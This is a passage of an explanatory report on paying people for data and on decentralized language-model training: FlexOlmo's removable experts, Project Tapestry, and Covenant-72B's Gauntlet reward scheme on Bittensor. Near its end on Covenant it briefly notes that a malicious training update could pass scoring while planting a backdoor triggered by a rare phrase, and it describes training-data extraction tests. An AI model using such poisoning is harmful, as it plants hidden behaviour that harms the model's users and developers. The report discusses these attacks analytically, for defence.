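Buyers who start with the cheapest sellers will buy disproportionately from people who need the money. Someone short of rent may accept 15 cents a minute, although a leak would hurt them as much as it would a richer person who refuses. Malwarebytes judged that Neon paid a low price for its users' privacy. People selling new kinds of data may find it even harder to judge an offer. *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (Wright, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a startup called Conduit, which is building a headband for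 controlling AI by thought, was offering $50 to people who let AI try to read their minds. Nobody can tell these people what a later model might infer from their recordings.

Neon replied that companies already know everything about people, so people might as well get paid for it. A ban on paying would take income from people who want it, while companies could still collect data for free. The auction would treat poorer sellers somewhat better than private haggling, because it pays everyone the same amount. In the example, a patient who would have sold for a cent also gets 99 cents.

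But a poor person's sale can also expose others. Suppose Ana needs money and values her privacy at 0.5, while Ben values his at 3. Ana sells her data for $0.25, but the data also leak 0.405 about Ben, which costs him about $1.20. The sale is worth about $0.90 to the platform, so the three together lose about $0.56. Ana has done nothing unreasonable, and paying her more would not help Ben.

Experiments show that the price people accept for their data depends heavily on how the buyer frames the offer. In a study published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper, then offered to exchange one for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.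 If Neon had recorded calls by default and charged people 15 cents a minute to stop, instead of paying them to be recorded, it would probably have measured a much lower value of privacy.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people sell their data at low prices even when they care a great deal about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore dispute the inference, made by many economists, that low prices show people care little about privacy, whatever they say in surveys. In the two-person case with v at 2, each person accepts $0.44 for their data but ends up with a total privacy loss worth $1.25. The studies behind the inference can also involve the same externality. In one that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, by Susan Athey and colleagues, MIT students handed over their friends' email addresses in return for pizza.

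## FlexOlmo: language models built from separately trained parts

A person who sells recordings to an AI company cannot remove them from a model the company has trained on them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, designed a language model that avoids this problem by storing what it learns from each owner's data in a separate part. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how data owners can train these parts on their own computers, and how anyone running the model can leave one out.

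### How a mixture of experts works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. It then transforms each token separately with a feedforward network, a small neural network that holds more than half of the layer's parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks, called experts, in each layer and runs only a few of them for each token. A router chooses which ones to run, using a list of numbers, called a routing vector, that it stores for each expert. The model represents each token as a list of the same length, and the router scores an expert by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and gives more weight to the outputs of those that score higher.

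Suppose a token's list is (1, 2) and the layer runs two experts out of three:

| Expert | Routing vector | Score | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 38% |
| Maths | (0, 1) | 2 | 62% |
| Code | (1, −0.5) | 0 | Not used |

The weights are proportional to e^score. Developers usually build models this way to save computation, and they train the router and all the experts together on data held in one place. In FlexOlmo, each expert except the public one belongs to a different data owner.

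### Training one expert without the others

1. A coordinator trains an ordinary model on public data and gives it to every owner. Shi and colleagues used 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of web text, which took 512 fast processors three days.
2. Each owner makes a second copy of the feedforward network in every layer. The original is the public expert, and the copy will become the owner's expert.
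3. The owner converts about 1,000 of its documents into lists of numbers with existing software. The average of these lists is the starting value of its routing vector.
4. The owner trains its expert and its routing vector on its own data. Everything else stays frozen, including the attention parameters and the public expert.
5. The owner sends the coordinator the finished expert and routing vector, and the coordinator adds them to the model.

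Freezing the shared parts keeps the experts compatible. If each owner trained a complete model, the attention parameters would change differently at each site and the experts would no longer work together. With those parts frozen, every expert learns to work with the same public expert, so it can also work with the others. In a test with three owners, the merged model's average score was 46.7 out of 100. Without freezing, it was 38.8, not much better than the public model's 36.9.

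An owner's router learns to tell that owner's data from public text, but it isn't trained on the other owners' data. It might therefore give the maths expert a high score for any token related to numbers, including many that suit the code expert better. Shi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of each owner's expert. If the amount were 0.6, the maths expert in the example would score 1.4 and the public expert would outrank it. The correction added about one point to the model's average score. Another point came from an optional last step, in which each owner picks out public documents similar to its own and the coordinator uses them to adjust only the routing vectors.

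*DistMoE* (2026) nevertheless finds that routers trained this way fall short when a model has to handle all the owners' subjects at once. It suggests this is partly because the public expert's routing vector is not trained on public data.

### The test with seven stand-in datasets

The main experiment simulated closed data with seven datasets: news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational texts, maths and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues assembled them from material that was or had been publicly available, and trained every expert themselves. The news and creative writing, for example, came from the same web crawl as the public data. The experiment can therefore show whether the parts work together, but not whether a publisher or a hospital would agree to take part or could manage the training.

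Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The finished model had 37 billion parameters, of which it used 20 billion for any one token. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks, and some of the results were:

| Tasks | Public model | Best single expert | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Continuing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Continuing news articles | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
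| Questions on scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Average of all groups of tasks | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their table imply a gain of 24%, half of which comes from maths and code. The public model had learned from general web text and could barely do either, so almost any specialised training would have helped. The combined model did better than each individual expert on general knowledge, which suggests that the experts complement each other. However, it did worse than the specialists on maths, code and poems.

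The strongest earlier method for merging separately trained models is branch-train-merge. It runs several complete models and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the models that suit the text. It scored 47.6, and FlexOlmo scored 10.1% higher.

A normally trained mixture is a harder comparison, because its developers can use all the data together. Shi and colleagues made this comparison with a smaller version of FlexOlmo that had three data owners and scored 47.8 with the optional router step. A normal mixture trained with the same amount of computation got through only half the data and scored 46.3. With all the data and twice the computation, it scored 51.5. Keeping the data apart therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points when computation was no constraint. The 1.5-point advantage at equal computation is less certain, because this test used only 100 questions per task.

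In another test, Shi and colleagues started from a stronger public model and added experts for maths and code. The resulting model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the institute's standard model after the same amount of training computation. But it needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer a question.

### One delivery instead of hundreds of rounds

The sizes of the models imply that each expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. An owner downloads the 28-gigabyte public model once and uploads its expert once, 45 gigabytes in total. Federated training of the public model would transfer 56 gigabytes per owner per round, or 28 terabytes over 500 rounds.

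Data owners using FlexOlmo also don't have to wait for each other. Each can train whenever it has spare processors and deliver a new version a year later, whereas the five drug companies in the AISB project had to finish every round together.

In this case, sending the model takes less communication than sending the data. The maths set had 20 billion tokens, which is about 80 gigabytes of text. But this is true only of very large owners. A hospital with 100,000 notes of 500 tokens each has 50 million tokens, or about 0.2 gigabytes. To train on 50 billion tokens, it would have to go through its notes a thousand times, and the expert would memorise many of them. In practice the hospital would stop much sooner and get a weaker expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces the full-size experts with adapters that have far fewer parameters to send, which might suit small owners better.

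### Taking an expert out again

In FlexOlmo, each owner trains from parameters that no other owner's data have changed. Deleting an owner's expert and routing vector therefore removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, without the retraining that an ordinary model would need. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

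Whoever runs the model can also include an expert for some users and not for others. A hospital could let its own doctors use the expert trained on its records while everyone else used the model without it. An expert trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use could likewise be left out for commercial users.

The guarantee has limits:

- The optional router step adjusts all the routing vectors together, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. After a withdrawal, the coordinator would have to repeat that step without the departing owner's selection.
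- Deletion works only on copies that somebody controls. The Allen Institute has published FlexOlmo's parameters, so anyone who has downloaded an expert can keep it.
- The unit of removal is the whole expert. If one patient withdraws consent, the hospital has to train its expert again, though this is much cheaper than retraining the entire model.

Removal also becomes harder when developers turn the model into a chatbot. FlexOlmo is a base model, which continues text but has not learned to follow instructions. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), which shares some of FlexOlmo's researchers, extended the method to that later training. The researchers found that freezing the shared parameters at this stage substantially hurt the model, probably because learning to follow instructions changes how a model uses attention as well as what it knows. Their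 method unfreezes the shared parameters in stages and averages the owners' versions after training. It then trains the router on 5% of the instruction data from every subject.

The merged model scored 49.1 on average, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained from an earlier stage on all the data. But the parameters that all the experts share now contain traces of every owner's data. Every expert's training changed the layers that take in tokens and predict the next one, and a further stage of training for maths and code also changed the attention parameters. To remove one owner, the coordinator would have to average the other owners' versions of these parameters again, which is possible only if it kept them, and then retrain the router. Someone must also hold a sample of every owner's instruction data in one place, which the original design avoided.

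### How much an expert gives away

Anyone who obtains an expert, including the coordinator, can try to extract its training text. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the maths set. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, had it generate the next 256 tokens ten times, and counted the document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

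| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which never saw the maths set | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |
| Model trained on the maths set alone | 1.6% |

The 0.1% consists of documents that are easy to guess from their openings. To check that the attack worked, Shi and colleagues ran it on a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, and the attack extracted 60%.

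Anyone who holds FlexOlmo's parameters can switch off the other experts, so 1.6% is probably a better guide than 0.7% to how much a determined attacker would recover. Shi and colleagues say the maths rates are a likely upper bound because the maths set was the smallest and training went over it three times. But their figures put the Reddit set at half that size, so training on 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes over it. The attack was also simple, and more elaborate methods have recovered far more from other models.

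Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on the data. A publisher might tolerate a leak of 160 articles in 10,000, but a hospital could not tolerate a leak of 160 patients' notes. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend that the owner train its expert with differential privacy. Each owner can decide whether to do this and choose its own epsilon, because nothing else in the design changes. Shi and colleagues did not test this option, so how much it would reduce accuracy is unknown. The reduction should be larger for small owners, since each expert trains on only one owner's records and a single person's data is harder to mask among fewer records.

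*MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the routing vector also indicates what the owner's data are mostly about, because it starts as the average of the owner's private documents. One document has little effect on an average of 1,000, which protects individuals, but a drug company may want to hide the subject of its data. Later training changes the vector somewhat, but probably not enough to disguise the subject. *MetaMoE* proposes mixing in similar public documents before averaging.

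### What the owner gets

FlexOlmo lets owners control their data and withdraw later. It does not pay them, and Shi and colleagues do not propose a way to measure each expert's value. An owner's cost is moderate by the standards of language models. Training an expert on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used to train the public model, would take roughly 1,800 processor-hours, or about $5,500 at $3 an hour. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because the owner has to run two experts at once.

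In return, the owner can use the others' experts. To judge whether that is worth having, it should compare the full model with the public model plus its own expert, which it could build and keep without delivering anything. Shi and colleagues tested each expert without the public one beside it, as *FlexMoRE* notes, so their results understate what an owner can do alone. Morrison and colleagues made the right comparison with four experts of their own, one of which learned to use software tools and another to refuse harmful requests:

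| Subject | Starting model | With that subject's expert only | With all four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Using tools | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

An owner that cares only about its own subject therefore gains almost nothing from the other owners. The maths owner benefits if it also wants to write code, because its coding score rises from 22.1 to 49.9. The design suits owners with different specialities who all need a general model. It would do much less for ten hospitals that each have a few thousand X-rays of the same kind, because each expert would learn from only one hospital's X-rays.

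FlexOlmo's separate parts would make some of the reward schemes from earlier sections easier to run. To calculate Shapley values for ten owners, a coordinator normally needs a model for each of 1,024 combinations. With FlexOlmo, it could test each combination by switching experts on and off, without training a new model. The coordinator could also withhold the other experts from an owner whose expert added little. This threat is stronger than in federated learning, because a FlexOlmo owner can train with only the public model.

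Paying owners whenever the router chooses their expert would be a poor rule, because an owner could earn more by making its routing vector longer. In the example at the start, doubling the maths vector from (0, 1) to (0, 2) raises its score from 2 to 4 and its weight from 62% to 92% without improving the expert.

These rewards remain hypothetical, because researchers have trained the experts so far. Morrison and colleagues trained all of theirs on research datasets, and *FlexMoRE* reuses six experts from the original experiment.

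### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry to build an open model that competes with the best commercial ones. Outside institutions are taking part, though the project trains its models in a more conventional way than FlexOlmo. Its chief science adviser is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The intended partners are countries and institutions that want AI suited to their own languages and laws, and whose data often cannot legally leave the country.

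The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* (2026) describes an "N+1" design with one central node and a few dozen "sovereign" nodes, each run by a partner. In rounds of federated learning, the centre reviews the partners' updates before combining them into a shared base model. Each partner can also adapt the base model into a version that it owns.

According to Wampler's slides *Consortium Training* (2026), training in a consortium differs from training on phones in that the nodes are fewer, much bigger and unequally equipped, train for longer between exchanges, and use some shared data as well as their own. Partners can publish their data, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, keep it in-house and send only model updates, or use it only for their own version of the model.

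Withdrawal is harder in Tapestry than in FlexOlmo because Tapestry does not keep each partner's contribution in a separate part. The workshop report mentions a history of contributions and the ability to roll back individual updates, but rolling back an update after others have trained on top of it leaves an error, as with any jointly trained parameters. Reviewing individual updates also conflicts with secure aggregation, which would hide them from the reviewers. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the project's technical site, lists secure aggregation, differential privacy and the study of leakage from updates among the topics a provisional working group has yet to define.

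### What Tapestry had trained by late 2026

The first results came on 1 September. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports two proofs of concept at four sites in India, Australia and the United States, which exchanged only model weights. The members at that point were:

- BharatGen, India's publicly funded language-model programme
- Monash University in Australia
- Stony Brook University in the United States
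- Flower Labs and Aitomatic, two technology companies

The web archive Common Crawl, the mobile-network association GSMA and the privacy-software developer OpenMined were joining for the next stage. Common Crawl (2026) said it would contribute expertise in web data and in covering more languages.

In the tests, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse, even though the total amount of training stayed the same. Unequal equipment also caused a problem. The Indian site had more processors and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. But when one site lost its connection, the others could continue from the latest update they had.

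The partners also tried to adapt a model to local culture by training it further on culturally specific text. This changed how the model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The result is a setback for the project because partners join largely to get models that reflect their own societies.

These were small experiments compared with the plans:

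| Planned date | Goal |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | Software for training at many sites, with a first legal and data framework |
| End of 2026 | A small model trained from scratch, and the first partner-owned versions |
| First half of 2027 | Larger training runs, and use by governments and industry |
| Summer 2027 or later | An attempt at a model as capable as the best, if there is enough computing power, data and money |

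The September to November stage was meant to move from two nodes to many and to produce data rules that partners could sign. At the end of November, the project's page still had results only from the first stage. Privacy will be easier to protect with more nodes, because when only two sites combine their updates, each can subtract its own from the total and recover the other's, even with secure aggregation.

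The Alliance promises contributors recognition, a say in governance, the improved base model and the right to adapt it. It mentions "contribution accounting" but gives no formula. According to Wampler's slides, the shared model is open-source and other users may adapt it too, so a country that contributed nothing could still download it. The main advantage of contributing would be that the shared model had learned from the contributor's own languages and institutions, much as hospitals in the brain-tumour study got a model that had learned from their own scanners.

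## Covenant-72B: paying strangers to train a model over the internet

The agents in earlier sections held data that others lacked, whereas those on Bittensor supply computing power and train on public text. Bittensor is a blockchain network, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and it pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI-related work. It divides the work among subnets, each with its own task and payment rule. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that strangers had trained on Subnet 3. Anyone with suitable chips could join the training without approval, and anyone can download the model.

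Because the training text is public, the project didn't need secure aggregation or added noise, and the organisers could inspect every update. They still had to work out how to send the updates over ordinary internet connections and how to pay strangers in a way that rewarded real work.

### Sending less, and less often

Large developers train on thousands of chips in one building, and the chips combine their gradients after every step. The internet is too slow for this. At four bytes per parameter, one gradient for Covenant-72B is 291 gigabytes, which takes more than an hour to download at 500 megabits a second.

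Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the agents cut this down. One round goes as follows:

1. Every agent starts from the same parameters and takes 30 training steps on its own share of the text, which lasts about 20 minutes.
2. It works out how far each parameter has moved and adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds.
3. It divides these values into chunks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest in each chunk, ignoring the sign.
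4. It rounds each of the 64 to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and attaches a 12-bit number giving its position in the chunk. It uploads only these.
5. Every agent downloads the updates that count in this round, averages them and applies the average, so that all copies of the model match again.

Federated averaging on Google's phones also relies on training for a while before reporting back, but the compression here is much more severe. A chunk takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32. This shrinks an update 146-fold, from 291 gigabytes to 2. Positions take up 12 of every 14 bits. A more efficient code could reduce them to about 7.4 bits each, making the whole update a third smaller, but Lidin and colleagues found that the encoding took too long.

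Dropping 98% of the values would lose a lot if the agent simply forgot them. Instead it keeps a running leftover:

*amount to send = 0.95 × old leftover + new change*

*new leftover = amount to send − what the agent actually sent*

Suppose a chunk has four values and the agent sends only the largest. The rounding is left out here.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
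| Change in round 1 | **0.5** (sent) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Leftover × 0.95 | 0 | 0.285 | −0.095 | 0.19 |
| Change in round 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Amount to send in round 2 | 0.1 | **0.485** (sent) | −0.095 | 0.29 |

The agent doesn't send the second value in round 1, but sends it in round 2 with most of its earlier change included. If a parameter moves slightly in the same direction every round, the agent therefore eventually sends its accumulated change. The factor of 0.95 makes old changes fade, which is sensible because the agent computed them from an outdated model.

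Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time training. But 70 seconds is too short for the connection speeds they give, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes about 145 seconds and downloading updates from 19 other agents takes ten minutes, so the chips would be idle for a third of the time. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes a second, which would be eight times as fast. Either way, the result is weak evidence that agents could train such a model from home.

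The traffic is also large even after compression. An agent that took part in all 6,190 rounds would have uploaded about 12 terabytes and downloaded nearly 200, some 45 times the size of the entire training text. The agents accepted this because they were pooling chips, and no single agent had enough.

### Paying for useful updates

Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the team behind the project, explains how an agent joins. It opens an online storage folder, posts the folder's location and a reading key on the blockchain, and starts uploading updates. Computers called validators then read the updates and score them. The scoring rule, Gauntlet, comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. It starts with the loss before and after a single agent's update:

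*loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)*

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the agent's update, β is a small step size and L(θ, D) is the model's loss on a random sample D of the training text. If the update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.490, the score is 0.010. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for an agent that does nothing differently, and a validator has time to test only a few agents each round. The order of the agents within a round is more reliable, so Gauntlet feeds that ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which keeps a running rating for each agent.

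Ratings alone would not stop cheating. Every update is public, so an agent could copy a good one and upload it as its own, or register twice and submit the same work under both names. To expose this, the validator assigns each agent its own portion of the text every round and keeps a record, μ, of whether the agent seems to have used it:

*new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × s*

The term s is +1 if the update lowers the loss more on the agent's assigned text than on random text, and −1 if less. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record changes. An honest agent's μ drifts towards 1. A copied update works no better on the copier's assigned text than on random text, so s is positive about half the time and μ stays near 0.

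The validator also runs some cheap checks. An agent fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model has drifted too far from the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four in a row cut it to about a third. The agent's score and its share of the pay are then:

*score = μ × rating*

*share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity over all agents*

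Suppose Agent A trains on twice the usual amount of text, Agent B on the usual amount, and Agent C copies A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in loss on random text | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Drop in loss on assigned text | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Rating | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| μ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Score | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| Score minus the lowest, squared | 729 | 441 | 0 |
| Share of the pay | 62% | 38% | 0% |

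The squaring rewards agents for combining their chips. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, one agent with ten chips would get 100 points before the division, while ten agents with one chip each would get 10 points between them. As Lidin and colleagues intended, this discourages people from registering many weak identities, but somebody who has only one chip also earns very little.

Subtracting the lowest score can leave an honest agent with nothing. If three honest agents score 30, 29 and 28, they receive 80%, 20% and nothing. The third agent could fix this by registering a dummy that does no work and scores zero, and the three would then receive about 36%, 33% and 31%. In a large run, some agent is probably failing the checks already, so the problem should be smaller in practice.

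The validator then picks the best-scoring agents, 15 in the first run and up to 20 for Covenant-72B, and only their updates go into the average. The others can still earn tokens but don't affect the model. An agent can't dominate the average by uploading a huge update, because everyone scales the updates to a similar length before averaging.

Gauntlet is close to the rule that would have suited the drug companies, which is to pay for how much an update improves predictions on trusted test data. It takes far less computation than the Shapley value because the validator tests each update by itself, not in combination with others. The drawback is that two agents who taught the model the same thing would both get full credit. Gauntlet works here because the validator can read all the text. A validator for ten hospitals would need to see X-rays from each of them and could not use secure aggregation.

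Some evidence suggests that the scores track useful work. In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues found that an agent training on 800,000 tokens a round soon outranked one training on 400,000, and an agent three rounds behind the others fell down the ranking. They then paid strangers to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In the first half, its loss fell faster than in a central run with the same number of agents and the standard amount of text, which suggests that some agents were processing extra text to earn more. The finished model did about as well as the central one on three benchmarks. Because nobody knows how much text went into it, the trial can't show that the method was efficient.

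Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can send one damaging update before its score falls, and that some harmful behaviour may never lower the score. The second problem is more worrying because Gauntlet measures loss on ordinary text, and an update could lower that loss while also teaching the model to respond badly to one rare phrase. The poisoning attack on language models described in an earlier section left test scores almost unchanged.

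### Who took part, and what they built

Press accounts give different numbers of agents because they measure different things. Clark, in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, puts the number at about 20, while Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre* reports more than 70 contributors. According to the technical report, at most 20 updates counted in any round, and at least 70 registered identities contributed at some point. On average, 24.4 agents submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of those updates counted. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because identities can change hands, but one person can also hold several, so the number of people could be smaller.

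Each agent needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which most people would not call commodity hardware. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, prices that at about $50 an hour and says the run was open "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". Cruz works on a competing Bittensor subnet, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. At about 21 minutes a round, 6,190 rounds take three months, so an agent that stayed throughout would have spent around $109,000. All the active agents together would have spent about $2.7 million, nearly a third of it on updates that the validators left out. This waste was partly deliberate, because spare agents can quickly replace those that leave.

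Agents did leave, and the team had to change the training schedule. Developers normally lower the step size gradually over a planned number of steps. Around the 80,000th step, the team saw that too few agents were taking part to process the planned text on that schedule, so it held the step size level for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. An operator with its own chips rarely has to do this, and the change shows that an open run still needed someone in charge of the settings. Lidin and colleagues do not measure whether it made the model worse.

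Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compare it with two centrally trained models of similar size, LLaMA-2-70B from Meta and K2 from the open research project LLM360.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
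| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

On seven benchmarks, Covenant-72B beat K2 on three and LLaMA-2-70B on two, despite having been trained on less text than either. Its lead on MMLU came from the last 90 rounds of training, when the agents switched from ordinary web text to a mixture with more instructions, code and maths, and its score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Before that, it was behind both models. The comparison shows that the agents' compressed updates can produce a model of roughly this standard, but it gives little evidence about whether training this way makes the model worse than central training on the same data.

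LLaMA-2, the standard for comparison, dates from 2023. Clark says Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a system that claims to have no controller. Dare's main charges, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports them, were that Steeves had:

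- cut off the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets
- taken away the team's power to moderate its own community channels
- withdrawn its subnet infrastructure without consultation
- sold tokens conspicuously during disagreements to put pressure on the team

Dare also said that Steeves dominated the three-person group that must approve changes to the network. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

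Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to cut off a subnet's tokens. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because they were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said that he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts, and that he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim about the three signatories. A website called Tao Papers published what it said were leaked documents and blockchain records on that point. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled.

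The two accounts of the token sales differ less than they seem to. On Bittensor, buying and selling a subnet's tokens changes how much new TAO it receives, and Steeves said his sales had worked that way, like anyone else's. A large enough holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special power. The remaining dispute is whether Steeves's sales were large enough to matter.

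The dispute also affected the agents, because they paid for chips in dollars and earned tokens. An agent that paid $50 an hour and earned tokens worth $55 would have made a profit before the announcement. After the token fell 15%, it would have lost about $3 an hour for equally useful work. Even if Gauntlet ranks agents fairly, they may still leave if a dispute between two people lowers the value of their reward.

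BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a blockchain services company, says that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026) gives a similar but vaguer account from Astrid Intelligence, a London company. Steeves's side responded by proposing to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens the owner has locked up for months or years. This would give agents some warning before an owner left, though BlockEden.xyz notes that it would also give more power to whoever can lock up the most tokens.

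### What became of the subnet

Covenant's code was public, and according to BlockEden.xyz, other participants restarted its three subnets without Covenant. Subnet 3 became Teutonic, with Steeves closely involved. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes him promising a larger model than the old team's, which had 72 billion parameters: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz expected the attempt in the second half of May.

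The model's size was a problem for any design in which every agent holds a full copy. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, more than the memory of eight B200 chips, so each agent would have needed a bigger machine just to store them. With Covenant's compression, each update would have been about 27 gigabytes.

Teutonic dropped the joint rounds. Agents download the current best model, the "king", and train it further however they like. A validator then compares this challenger with the king on the same text, and the challenger takes over only if it is better by a set margin and the difference is very unlikely to be luck. TAO Daily reports that the agent behind the current king receives all of the subnet's rewards. Copying the king earns nothing, so the validator doesn't need to assign data. But agents no longer pool their computing, and all the work on a losing model is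 wasted.

The first full contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels. The makers market the resulting model as having 10 billion parameters, but it has 8.6 billion. It scored 75.3 on MMLU against Covenant-72B's 67.1, and averaged 62.3 over 11 benchmarks against 57.6. That would be striking for a model an eighth of the size, but the model's documentation does not name the 12 datasets involved or state whether anyone checked them for the benchmark questions. Agents chose their own training text, and a little test material in it could raise the scores considerably.

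The next model is much larger but still far short of the promised trillion parameters. greyAll hosts a copy of its starting point, *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, which has about 110 billion parameters, all set to random numbers. A challenger would have to download 220 gigabytes to begin. The trillion-parameter run had apparently not started by early December 2026.

### Other ways to train over the internet

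Two earlier efforts chose their participants. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, used up to 14 groups of eight chips. Prime Intellect invited anyone to offer computing through its platform, but Lidin and colleagues class the run as open only to approved contributors. INTELLECT-1's agents took 100 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 for Covenant-72B, yet each exchange took over eight minutes because the updates were much less compressed. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model on the Psyche network that Nous Research started, also admitted only approved contributors.

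Orion-100B, from Cruz's team at Macrocosmos, is designed to lower the cost of joining. It splits the model's layers into 16 consecutive parts, and each agent holds one part, rather than the whole model, on a single chip. A batch of text passes through the 16 agents in order. An agent can join with one older chip at about $1.25 an hour, but it now has to send its results to the next agent at every step. A layer at each boundary between parts compresses these results from 141 megabytes to 2.2.

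Macrocosmos trained the model on 48 rented chips at five data centres in the United States, at about 65% of the speed the chips would have reached in one building. The run lasted two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used to train Covenant-72B. At that pace, the same chips would have needed about five years to match Covenant-72B's total. The cost would have been about $2.5 million, similar to Covenant's for a larger model. Cruz presents the run as proof that the system works, but it is not yet open to strangers. An earlier version that was open to them collapsed almost at once in June 2025 from overload and attacks.

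| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight B200 chips | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | The organisers' own rented chips | Not reported |

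MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25. The Consilience figure comes from an early version of a model still in training, so it is weak evidence about the method.

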